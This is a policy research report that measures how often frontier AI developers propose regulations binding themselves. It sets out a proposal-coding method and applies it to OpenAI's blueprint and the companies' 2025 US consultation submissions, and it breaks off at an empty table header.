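# How often frontier AI developers propose rules that would bind themselves

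## The companies, the documents and the laws

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also try to shape the rules for those models. They answer official consultations, publish plans for legislation, write to lawmakers about particular bills and pay lobbyists. They also set their own policies on how they will handle severe risks. Some of their proposals would constrain the company making them, while others would constrain only foreign rivals, customers or government agencies, or would lift a rule the company would otherwise have to follow.

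The mix matters because lawmakers hear from so few firms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, advised on all nine. The politics have also shifted away from regulation since 2023, when OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models. The federal government now opposes any attempt by American states to regulate them.

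### The companies

The comparison covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and includes Amazon where it has made its own submissions. All of them train large models, but not all of them depend on those models for their income.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell AI and little else, so a rule that delays a frontier model delays their main product. Google (a subsidiary of Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their money from advertising, software, shopping or cloud computing, so the same delay affects one of their several lines of business. But a rule about data centres, or about businesses that put AI into their products, affects these larger companies in ways it may not affect Anthropic. xAI, which makes Grok, began as an AI-only company, but Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in 2026.

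Some of the companies also have a financial stake in their rivals. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A rule that appears to burden only a competitor may therefore also cost the company that proposes it, by reducing the value of its investment or its sales of computing power.

The developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A closed developer keeps them on its own servers and sells access, while an open one lets people download them. Anthropic keeps Claude closed. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but released two smaller open ones in 2025, and Google offers the open Gemma family alongside its closed Gemini models. Meta became known in the field for its open Llama models.

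A closed developer can withdraw a dangerous model by switching off access. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies, so a duty to withdraw models would burden it much more. A ban on publishing weights, by contrast, would place no burden on a fully closed developer and could remove some of its cheapest competition.

### The documents

A consultation response is a written answer to a government's public call for views. In the United States, that call is often a Request for Information. Officials read the response, and the government usually publishes it. It is not binding, so a company can say something different the next year.

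Published regulatory plans have a wider audience of legislators, journalists and the public. The company chooses the subject and the timing, and again has no obligation to keep to what it proposes. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) identifies and compares the main plans of five companies, which do not include xAI. Most are policy papers from 2026, but Microsoft's dates from 2023 and Meta's is an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

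Companies send letters on bills to a bill's sponsor, a committee or a governor. These letters are more specific than a plan because the company has to take a position on actual clauses, and they arrive while the text can still change. The sender or the recipient makes many of them public, but some stay private, and nobody has to publish what a company's staff say in a meeting. The letters bind nobody, though they may influence the final law.

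Unlike the other documents, lobbying reports are required by law. Companies that lobby the US Congress or federal agencies file them every quarter, and anyone can read them. Each report gives the amount spent, the issues and often the bill numbers, but it need not state whether the company wanted a bill to pass. The reports therefore show where a company spent effort, but on their own they reveal little about whom it wanted to constrain.

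The last type is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Customers, researchers and regulators read it. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, as the California legislature acknowledged in a finding at the start of its 2025 law, SB 53. That law now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The company still chooses most of the content and may revise it, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The safety framework is the only one of the five types that can legally bind the company that writes it.

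### The laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reprints the California statute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow the California definitions almost word for word. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million.

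Their common target is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

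The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller models. According to CSIS, its basic duties start at 10²³ training operations and all of its duties apply from 10²⁵, though the European AI Office can designate a smaller model as subject to all of them.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a risk summary with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
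| New York RAISE Act | Framework and risk summaries as in California; report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
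| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All covered models: technical documentation and a copyright policy. Most powerful models: also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in force since August 2025; Commission able to fine since 2 August 2026 |

The law firm O'Melveny gives the penalty under the California law, and another firm, Davis Polk, gives the New York law's starting date. The Next Web reported on the EU's fining powers when they took effect in August 2026.

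The state laws have strict procedural requirements but loose substantive ones. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for a framework and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could follow. The drawback is that a careless company that has promised little can comply, just as a cautious one can.

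New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. Any solvent company can meet this condition, because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details.

Outside audits have been the hardest provision to keep. According to CSIS, California legislators added a duty to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it disappeared during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audit requirement, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state's significant step beyond California and New York. More generally, CSIS found that the most burdensome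 state proposals failed, while the ones that became law matched what the industry already did.

It is uncertain which companies the state laws cover. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI of only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Taken literally, this count would mean that the laws don't cover Anthropic or Google. But developers seldom publish their training compute, and the statutes also count compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the true number is probably higher. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* treats the Illinois law as covering both Anthropic and OpenAI. Coverage matters here because a company that supports a rule it expects to be exempt from is not offering to bind itself.

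In Europe, the Act sets out the duties for the most powerful models in broad terms and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign or decline. The Code covers risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It also calls for outside evaluation, but a company may skip this if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

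The baseline therefore changes over time. A company that recommended mandatory safety frameworks in early 2025 was asking for a new legal duty. A large developer that makes the same recommendation in late 2026 is asking for something California already requires of it, though the recommendation might extend the duty to competitors elsewhere.

### CAISI and preemption

Congress has passed no comparable law. The federal government instead evaluates AI models, often before their release, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. Developers frequently provide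 versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do.

The arrangement depends on developers' consent. NIST describes any product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary, and an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised that scheme in August without publishing it. So a company that proposes to "strengthen CAISI" may mean adding staff to an office that developers can stop working with, or giving that office the power to stop a release.

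The office's status is unsettled. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called it by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reported that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Company documents from before the change use the older name.

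Preemption is when US federal law overrides state law. Its effect on a developer would depend on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* covers a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Either draft could remove the same state obligations, but the federal ones would be very different. Congress had enacted neither by early December 2026.

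Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found states increasingly regulating anyway. New York's and Illinois' own laws include a milder way to avoid duplicate rules. New York lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a designated federal standard, if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois offers something similar for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires an independent audit.

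### What it takes to bind the author

A company can write "AI should be regulated" in a consultation response, a plan and a letter to a governor without committing itself to anything, because the sentence doesn't specify who must do what. A ban on selling chips to China would satisfy it as well as a licence requirement for frontier models would.

From 2028, Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. A company above the revenue threshold that proposes this rule is therefore proposing to bind itself. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of what the company has published and must report any material deviation from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary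 and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If it skips the audit, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Two things weaken the rule, however. Much of what the auditor checks is whether the company has followed a framework it wrote itself, and the penalties are small. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. That share is smaller for bigger companies, whereas the EU's 3% fine grows in proportion to revenue.

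Most proposals are more specific than a slogan but less specific than a statute. A company may endorse "independent assessment" without saying who picks the assessor or what happens after a bad result, or back a "national standard" without saying how strict it should be. Pielemeier and colleagues headed their review of the five companies' plans "A variety of proposals without clear rules".

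## How to code whom a proposal binds

A single policy document can contain dozens of proposals that would bind different parties. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), asks the federal government to override state AI laws, AI companies to attach data about origin to synthetic images and video, and users to take responsibility for what they do with AI. One label for the whole document would hide most of these differences, so the method below codes each proposal separately. It records whom the proposal would bind, how firmly, how much it would add to what the author already does, and on what conditions the author offers it.

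### Splitting a document into proposals

The standard tool for coding whom a proposal binds is the institutional grammar, which Crawford and Ostrom introduced in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). It breaks a statement about conduct into up to five parts: who it covers, whether they must, may or must not act, what the action is, when the statement applies, and what happens if they don't comply. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) illustrates it with Ostrom's example of a village where residents must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. A statement with all five parts is a rule. One without the "or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the "must", "may" or "must not" is a strategy, which describes only what people usually do.

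The Illinois audit duty is a full rule because a large developer that skips the yearly audit faces a penalty. The blueprint suggests "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities". That sentence has a "who", a "must" and an action, but no penalty or amount, so it is a norm in the grammar's terms. Writing each proposal in five parts shows which parts the company left blank.

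Coders need a rule for splitting compound sentences. *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) describes software for coding text in the current version of the grammar, and gives the example of an officer who must "fine and report" a violator. Full coding splits this into two statements, one for each action. A coarser rule works better for company documents, because some authors write long lists and others write long sentences. Each listed item counts as one proposal, and the coder splits it only if its parts would bind different parties. The coder leaves out statements of belief, background and descriptions of what the company already does, and counts a repeated proposal once.

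Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used a similar unit on a large scale. They split rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency into single obligations, each with an actor, a word such as "must", an action and an object, and found 12,243 obligations in the proposed versions of 29 rules. They also report criticisms that RegData, an older method that counts words such as "shall" and "prohibited" in federal regulations, misses waivers and exemptions and does not separate an agency's duties from a company's. In a count of self-binding proposals, the first flaw would leave out requests for relief, and the second would make a call for more government research look like a constraint on industry.

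### Coding the target

Each proposal gets one of five targets.

| Target | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Author alone | Only the company making the proposal would have to act or refrain | A promise in its own safety framework |
| Author and peers | The company and others like it would have to act or refrain | A yearly audit for every large frontier developer |
| Others only | Private parties would have to act or refrain, but the author would not | Liability for users |
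| Government | A public body would have to act, and no rule on the author would get lighter | More staff for CAISI |
| Relief for the author | A rule that covers or would cover the author would disappear, shrink or start later | Preemption of state AI laws |

The first two are self-binding proposals. The code depends on how a proposal would affect its author's own obligations. A relief request usually asks a government to do something, so a coder who looked only at the grammatical subject would misfile it under "government".

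A proposal to preempt state rules often comes with a proposed federal law. The coder then records two proposals: a relief request for removing the state rules and a self-binding proposal for any federal duty that would replace them. The same approach applies to letters on bills, so the coder records a request to delete an audit clause as a relief request and a request to add one as a self-binding proposal.

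A rule can cover the developer that proposes it without adding any burden, as a ban on publishing model weights would for a developer that never publishes them. The coder records such a proposal as self-binding and notes under "added burden" that there is none. If the developer would fall outside the rule's threshold, however, the coder records the target as "others only".

If a company doesn't say whom its proposed rule would bind, but a rule of that kind would apply to the company, the coder records "author and peers". This raises the self-binding count, which makes the test less likely to conclude wrongly that companies avoid binding themselves.

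### Binding strength, added burden and conditions

Binding strength has four levels:

1. **Voluntary.** The company can decline or stop without legal consequences.
2. **Disclosure.** The law would make it publish or report something.
3. **Duty.** The law would require or forbid some other conduct, normally with a penalty.
4. **Stop power.** An authority could block, delay or withdraw a model.

Levels 2 to 4 are for mandatory rules. When a company asks for a legal requirement but mentions no penalty, the coder uses level 3 and notes that no penalty was mentioned. A promise in a safety framework is level 1 unless a law requires the company to keep it, as California law has since January 2026.

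The coder marks whether a proposal adds a burden as yes, no or unclear, by comparing it with what the company was already doing, or already had to do, when it published the document. A company's own account of its current practice is useful evidence, because companies often say they already follow the standards they recommend.

The last field is for conditions. Some proposals take effect only if competitors accept the same rule, and others only if the government grants something in exchange. The coder records each half of an exchange as a separate proposal and links the two, so readers can see what the company wanted in return for its offer.

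### The two rates

Let S be the number of self-binding proposals, O the number that bind others only, and R the number of relief requests. The self-binding rate is

S ÷ (S + O + R).

The denominator includes every proposal that would constrain a private party or reduce the proposing company's own regulatory burden. It excludes duties on government, because otherwise a company's rate would fall each time it requested more public spending.

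The strict rate has the same denominator, but its numerator includes only self-binding proposals that are mandatory and add a burden, which leaves out those whose burden is "unclear". The first rate measures how often a company talks about constraining itself, while the strict rate measures how often it asks for a law that would make it do something new.

### OpenAI's blueprint, coded in full

OpenAI published the blueprint on 13 January 2025. This report's own count, below, covers the blueprint's list of aims for a US strategy on frontier model security and its three lists headed "Solutions". Where OpenAI wrote that companies "could" do something, the item counts as a voluntary proposal. Funding AI literacy is a joint task for government and industry, but it counts under government because it depends on public money.

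| Target | Proposals | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Author alone | None | 0 |
| Author and peers | Limit exports of frontier models to adversary nations; take part in voluntary testing; form a consortium on national security work; help develop training programmes; four steps against child sexual abuse material; three on the provenance of audio and video; give people control over personalisation and their data; protect creators from unauthorised digital replicas; help government learn from newly digitised public data; provide compute to public universities | 15 |
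| Others only | Hold users responsible for the effects of how they use AI | 1 |
| Relief for the author | Let companies share frontier models with allies; choose disclosure requirements carefully and protect trade secrets; preempt state rules; let AI learn from publicly available information; speed up permits for AI infrastructure | 5 |
| Government | Write best practices and streamline contact with security agencies; lead an international coalition on safety standards; share threat briefings and test results; encourage wide deployment; support standards and their recognition abroad; share security expertise; open secure computing facilities; adopt AI in public services; fund AI literacy; digitise public data; form a compact with allies; adopt an education strategy; fund research computing; lead on energy technology; pay for power and data lines; back infrastructure financially | 16 |

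The denominator includes 21 of the 37 proposals. The self-binding rate is 15 out of 21, or 71%, and the strict rate is 1 out of 21, or 5%.

Most of the gap comes from the word "should". The proposals on child safety and provenance describe what AI companies should do but include no law to make them do it. OpenAI also wrote that it had already established "robust child safety measures", was deploying provenance methods and gave users control over their data. These proposals describe good conduct but would have changed little at OpenAI, though some would have meant more change for careless competitors.

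The testing pathway is the blueprint's main proposal on severe risks. Companies that develop large language models could work with the government to define evaluations, test models and exchange information. In return, they would receive preemption from state rules on the types of risk that the national security agencies handled. This is a voluntary self-binding proposal linked to a relief request. The commitment added little for OpenAI, which had already agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test its models. The relief was much larger, because preemption would have stopped states from regulating the same risks. The request came a few months after California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed. Watkins and Westphal, following earlier scholars, count rewards as well as punishments among the consequences attached to a statement. On that reading, preemption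 is the pathway's "or else" in the form of a reward.

Two proposals would be mandatory for OpenAI. A limit on exporting frontier models to adversary nations would bind every American developer, but OpenAI kept its leading models on its own servers and did not offer its services in China, so the limit would not have added to its burden. A requirement to give computing power to public universities would have added a real burden, although the proposal's word "meaningful" is too vague to show how large. That requirement concerns access and workforce training, so none of the 37 proposals would have placed a new mandatory duty on OpenAI to reduce the risk of severe harm.

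The rates shift with the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Self-binding rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|
| As defined above | 15 of 21 (71%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| Government duties added to the denominator | 15 of 37 (41%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Child-safety items merged into one, provenance items into another | 10 of 16 (63%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Four proposals given triple weight | 19 of 29 (66%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |

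The four weighted proposals are the testing pathway, preemption, access to public information for training, and compute for universities. Two are self-binding and two are relief requests, so giving them more weight moves the self-binding rate closer to 50%. Another reader might choose four different proposals. Weighting can correct an obvious absurdity, such as counting a promise to support law enforcement partnerships as equal to the removal of all state regulation of a risk. It also makes the result depend on the coder's priorities, which is a good reason to publish the unweighted count first.

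The self-binding rate ranges from 41% to 71% in this table, and a company could raise it further by splitting its promises into more bullet points. The strict rate is at most 10%, but it depends on a single proposal and would be zero if a coder decided that a requirement with no stated amount adds no definite burden.

### The same document in AGORA

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is the closest existing database. It is a collection of AI laws, standards and other governance documents run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project. The *AGORA Dataset* (2026) reached version 1.30.0 in June. Its record of OpenAI's blueprint describes the document as applying primarily to the government.

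That tag is defensible because 21 of the 37 proposals are addressed to government. Sixteen give a government something to do, and five ask it to lift, narrow or hold back a rule. But the field takes only one value per document, so it leaves out the 15 proposals addressed to OpenAI and its peers and doesn't distinguish a request for more power lines from a request for preemption.

AGORA codes at a finer level for other purposes. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators usually divide a document into segments and decide which of 77 thematic codes apply to each, and a second annotator then reviews their decisions. The codes cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and fields of application. None of them indicates whether a provision would bind the party that wrote it. That question rarely arises for statutes, which make up much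 of the database, because legislatures do not usually regulate themselves. The blueprint's thematic tags have not yet had their second review.

AGORA's record also lists the blueprint as "enacted" by a private company on the day it came out. A user who filtered the database for enacted documents would therefore find the blueprint, even though it is a list of requests that bound nobody.

### Agreement between coders

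No second coder has checked the blueprint count, and several of its entries are disputable. "Carefully choosing disclosure requirements" could be a request for lighter disclosure or neutral advice to government. Faster permits could count as help from government, since OpenAI's suppliers would hold many of them. If a second coder moved those two items and the export policy for allies from relief to government, the self-binding rate would rise to 15 out of 18, or 83%. If the coder instead dropped the consortium, the training programmes and the help with public data, reasoning that proposals worded with "could" bind nobody, the rate would fall to 12 out of 18, or 67%.

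Researchers measure this kind of disagreement by having two people code the same material independently. The simple percentage on which they agree flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders read 40 proposals and decide whether each is self-binding. Both say yes to 10 and both say no to 22. The first alone says yes to 2, and the second alone says yes to 6. They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%. The first coder says yes 30% of the time and the second 40%. Coders who answered at random at those rates would both say yes in 12% of cases (0.3 × 0.4) and both say no in 42% (0.7 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than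 chance. Researchers commonly call anything above about 0.6 substantial.

Kappa matters most when one answer is rare, as with the strict rate. If each coder finds 4 of the 40 proposals to be mandatory with an added burden, but they pick none of the same ones, they still agree on 32 of the 40 (80%) because both reject most of the list. Chance agreement is now 82%, so kappa is −0.11. Reporting only the 80% would hide the coders' failure to agree on any proposal that counts toward the strict rate.

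Watkins and Westphal reported 80% agreement on a first subset of their material, which they described as very strong. Fan and Yao measured agreement between human readers and a language model, and reported a kappa of 0.82 on whether a comment addressed a given obligation and about 0.70 on whether the comment supported or opposed that obligation. Judging a commenter's position was harder than identifying the subject, and coding whom a proposal binds is more like judging a position.

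### Coding by language model

Hand coding is practical for a few companies but slow for the thousands of submissions a federal consultation attracts, so researchers now use language models for part of the work. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account for American AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets (the public files of a proposed rule or a Request for Information) across ten agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, unreadable files, supplementary attachments and near-identical campaign letters, which left 2,664 comments.

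They then converted the files to text and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract each sentence that cited a source, together with the source and the comment's author. Citations came as links, footnotes or reference lists, so they wrote a separate prompt for each. To test the results, four people first marked up six comments. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 on where a citation began and ended and 1.00 on its type. The team then annotated another 101 documents by hand and compared the model's output with those annotations.

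| Item extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a citation | 82% | 90% |
| Link | 80% | 82% |
| Footnote or reference | 81% | 81% |
| Author's name | 89% | 88% |
| Author's affiliation | 76% | 65% |

Precision is the share of the model's extractions that were right, and recall is the share of the real items it found. Even with near matches counted as correct, the model missed about one citing sentence in ten, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong.

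Proposals are harder to identify than citations because they often lack a visible marker such as a footnote number. Finding out whom a proposal binds can also require knowledge of the company's products and the laws in force at the time. Tran and colleagues did not attempt to code this, and they note that their data do not record which policy options a comment endorses. If a model missed a tenth of all proposals at random, the self-binding rate would stay roughly the same, but a model might miss some types more than others. A sentence beginning "companies should" is easy to find, whereas a relief request may take the form of advice to "promote transparency consistent with competitiveness".

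One precaution is to store each code with the text that supports it. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the topics in 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on digital fairness. The model produced 15,368 labels supported by 20,951 verbatim quotations, and a reader can trace any label back to its source. Their system identifies topics rather than targets, but the same design would let a reader check why a coder had called a sentence a relief request.

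### Earlier comparisons of company positions

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a count of proposals by whom they would bind. The nearest comparison is by Pielemeier and colleagues, as part of the MAP-AI project. They sorted five companies' positions into three areas: whether to slow or stop frontier development; development, deployment and disclosure; and collective action, which includes preemption and cooperation between countries. They used three documents for Anthropic, two for OpenAI and one each for Google, Microsoft and Meta, and published a spreadsheet with the details behind their summaries.

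This comparison works well for showing how the companies' 2026 plans differ on a topic such as audits. It cannot show how often the companies propose rules that would bind themselves, because the researchers chose the topics and described a position on each. It also omits requests for relief on copyright or building permits, which fall outside its three areas. Finally, it uses more sources for Anthropic than for Meta, so Anthropic had more chances to mention a subject.

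In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a lobbying indicator covering seven companies, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. A short paragraph on each company described how it had responded to the EU's AI Act, state legislation and attempts to preempt state laws. The indicator shows what companies did when faced with an actual bill, which is a harder test than a plan they write for themselves. It leaves out proposals that the companies initiated, so a company got no credit for volunteering for a rule that no legislator had suggested.

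In 9 of the indicator's 21 cells, the institute reported finding no publicly available information. For Google and Meta, it also cited the positions of trade associations they had ties to. Those positions are reasonable evidence of influence, but a member may disagree with its association, so the count of self-binding proposals uses only documents that a company issued in its own name.

Other recent work covers related questions. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, compares what technology companies, investors, universities and civil society groups told the White House when it asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on whether they kept promises they made in 2023. These scores don't show whether a company supports or opposes legislation, since it could keep every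 promise and still oppose all new laws.

### What the coding cannot capture

Company staff can tell an official in a meeting what the company would never publish, and lobbying reports need not include the outcome the company wanted. If companies ask for relief from rules mostly in private, a count of public documents will overstate how often they propose to bind themselves. Trade associations create a similar problem. Tran and colleagues found that associations cited legal and government sources more often than individual businesses did, and suggested that the two divide the work between them. A company could likewise publish its commitments under its own name and leave the objections to its association.

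A company that never mentions outside audits may oppose them, may not care, or may have covered them in another document. The rates exclude topics a company doesn't mention, so a company that makes one self-binding proposal and no others scores 100%. Each rate should therefore appear with the number of proposals, and comparisons between companies work best on documents that answer the same questions.

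Vague language is the hardest problem. Watkins and Westphal interviewed 76 people involved in restoring woodland around Chicago and found that they almost never stated complete rules. They told stories about how things get done, and the researchers had to reconstruct the rules by hand after their usual software coding failed. Policy papers are more orderly than interviews, but their writers often have a reason to stay general. In its blueprint, OpenAI offers "developers and users" freedom in exchange for following common-sense standards and "being held accountable when they don't". It names no standard and no one who would hold them accountable. Even "developers" is ambiguous, since OpenAI often uses the word for customers who build products with its tools, and in that sense the sentence would not bind OpenAI.

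## What the companies told US consultations

Consultation responses are the easiest of the five document types to compare, because every company answers the same question by the same deadline. They also show how a company's position changes from one consultation to the next.

### The calls of 2023 and 2024

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked how audits, assessments and certification could make AI developers accountable. OpenAI answered that it supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Few rules would bind a company more firmly than licensing, because an authority that grants licences can also refuse them. But the requirements would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling at the time.

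Anthropic wanted the government to make developers disclose how they evaluate their models and what they find, register large training runs in advance, and let outsiders probe a model for weaknesses before its release. Google preferred to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee health, finance and other sectors, with the federal standards agency NIST advising them.

NTIA asked again in early 2024, this time about models whose weights anyone can download. Meta (2024) replied that an open approach leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market". According to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, the company also argued that developers should decide for themselves how to release their models.

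### The March 2025 submissions

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what to put in a national AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal research programme that published the responses, the Plan was meant to sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The call closed on 15 March, and the government published 10,068 responses.

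The table below shows this report's own coding of the main proposals by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six subjects. A company gets one code for each target it addresses within a subject, however many proposals it makes, so that long lists of proposals don't count for more.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | **Self-binding:** voluntary testing with government; a requirement to give computing power to public universities | **Self-binding:** required testing if evidence shows critical risks; security conditions in federal contracts; encouragement to disclose more | **Self-binding:** documentation for businesses that deploy its models. **Relief:** no broad disclosure mandates |
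| Export controls and Chinese models | **Self-binding:** no American AI systems for China and its allies. **Others:** tighter chip controls on China. **Relief:** lighter limits for most other countries | **Self-binding:** export limits on some model weights. **Others:** tighter chip controls | **Relief:** lighter rules for US cloud providers |
| Government testing capacity | **Government:** a single "front door" for AI companies, with secure test sites | **Government:** keep the AI Safety Institute; develop national security tests | **Government:** voluntary evaluations and expertise on weapons and cyber risks |
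| Energy permits | **Relief:** faster permits and exemptions from environmental review | **Relief:** faster permits | **Relief:** permit and transmission reform |
| Copyright | **Relief:** fair use for AI training | No proposal | **Relief:** fair use and data-mining exceptions |
| Liability | **Relief:** protection for companies that join voluntary testing | No proposal | **Others:** deployers answer for the steps they control. **Relief:** no developer liability for users' misuse |

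Under this coding, the self-binding rate is 2 out of 4 (50%) for Anthropic, 2 out of 7 (29%) for OpenAI and 1 out of 7 (14%) for Google. The counts are so small that one disputed code can change a rate substantially. Excluding Anthropic's proposal on model weights, for example, would lower its rate to 1 out of 3 (33%). All three companies also wanted the government to buy AI faster and with less paperwork. Adding procurement as a seventh subject would lower the rates to 40%, 25% and 13% without changing the order.

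The strict rate, which counts only proposals for mandatory rules that add a burden, is 1 out of 7 for OpenAI and zero for Google. OpenAI's one such proposal is the university computing requirement, which it copied from its January blueprint. Anthropic's rate is 1 out of 4 if security conditions in federal contracts count as a legal duty, and zero if they count as voluntary because a company can decline the contract.

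Of the three submissions, only Anthropic (2025) proposed a legal duty to test models for severe risks. It wrote that "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems" if evidence showed that AI systems pose critical national security risks. The government would first need the staff and equipment to gather such evidence. The submission also reported that Anthropic's newest model showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development, so the company's own tests already provided some evidence of such risks. Anthropic did not say who would decide whether the condition had been met. It already ran these tests, so the duty would mostly have bound less careful competitors, although it would also have prevented Anthropic from dropping the tests.

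OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". It said its proposals derived from the January blueprint, with an update on copyright. But the March submission omits all nine of the blueprint's proposals on child safety, the provenance of audio and video, control over personal data, and digital replicas of creators. Those nine made up more than half of the blueprint's self-binding proposals, though few would have changed much at OpenAI.

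Google (2025) wanted testing to be standardised, and wanted countries to accept evaluations that a developer had completed with its home government, so that developers would not have to repeat them in each market. It supported model cards, short public descriptions of a model, and said they were already an industry norm. It opposed mandatory disclosure that would reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's protections.

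The next table applies the same coding to Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It relies on passages quoted or summarised in three sources: Carvão and colleagues, Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*. A dash therefore means that none of the three reports a proposal, and the table gives no rates.

| Subject | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
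|---|---|---|---|
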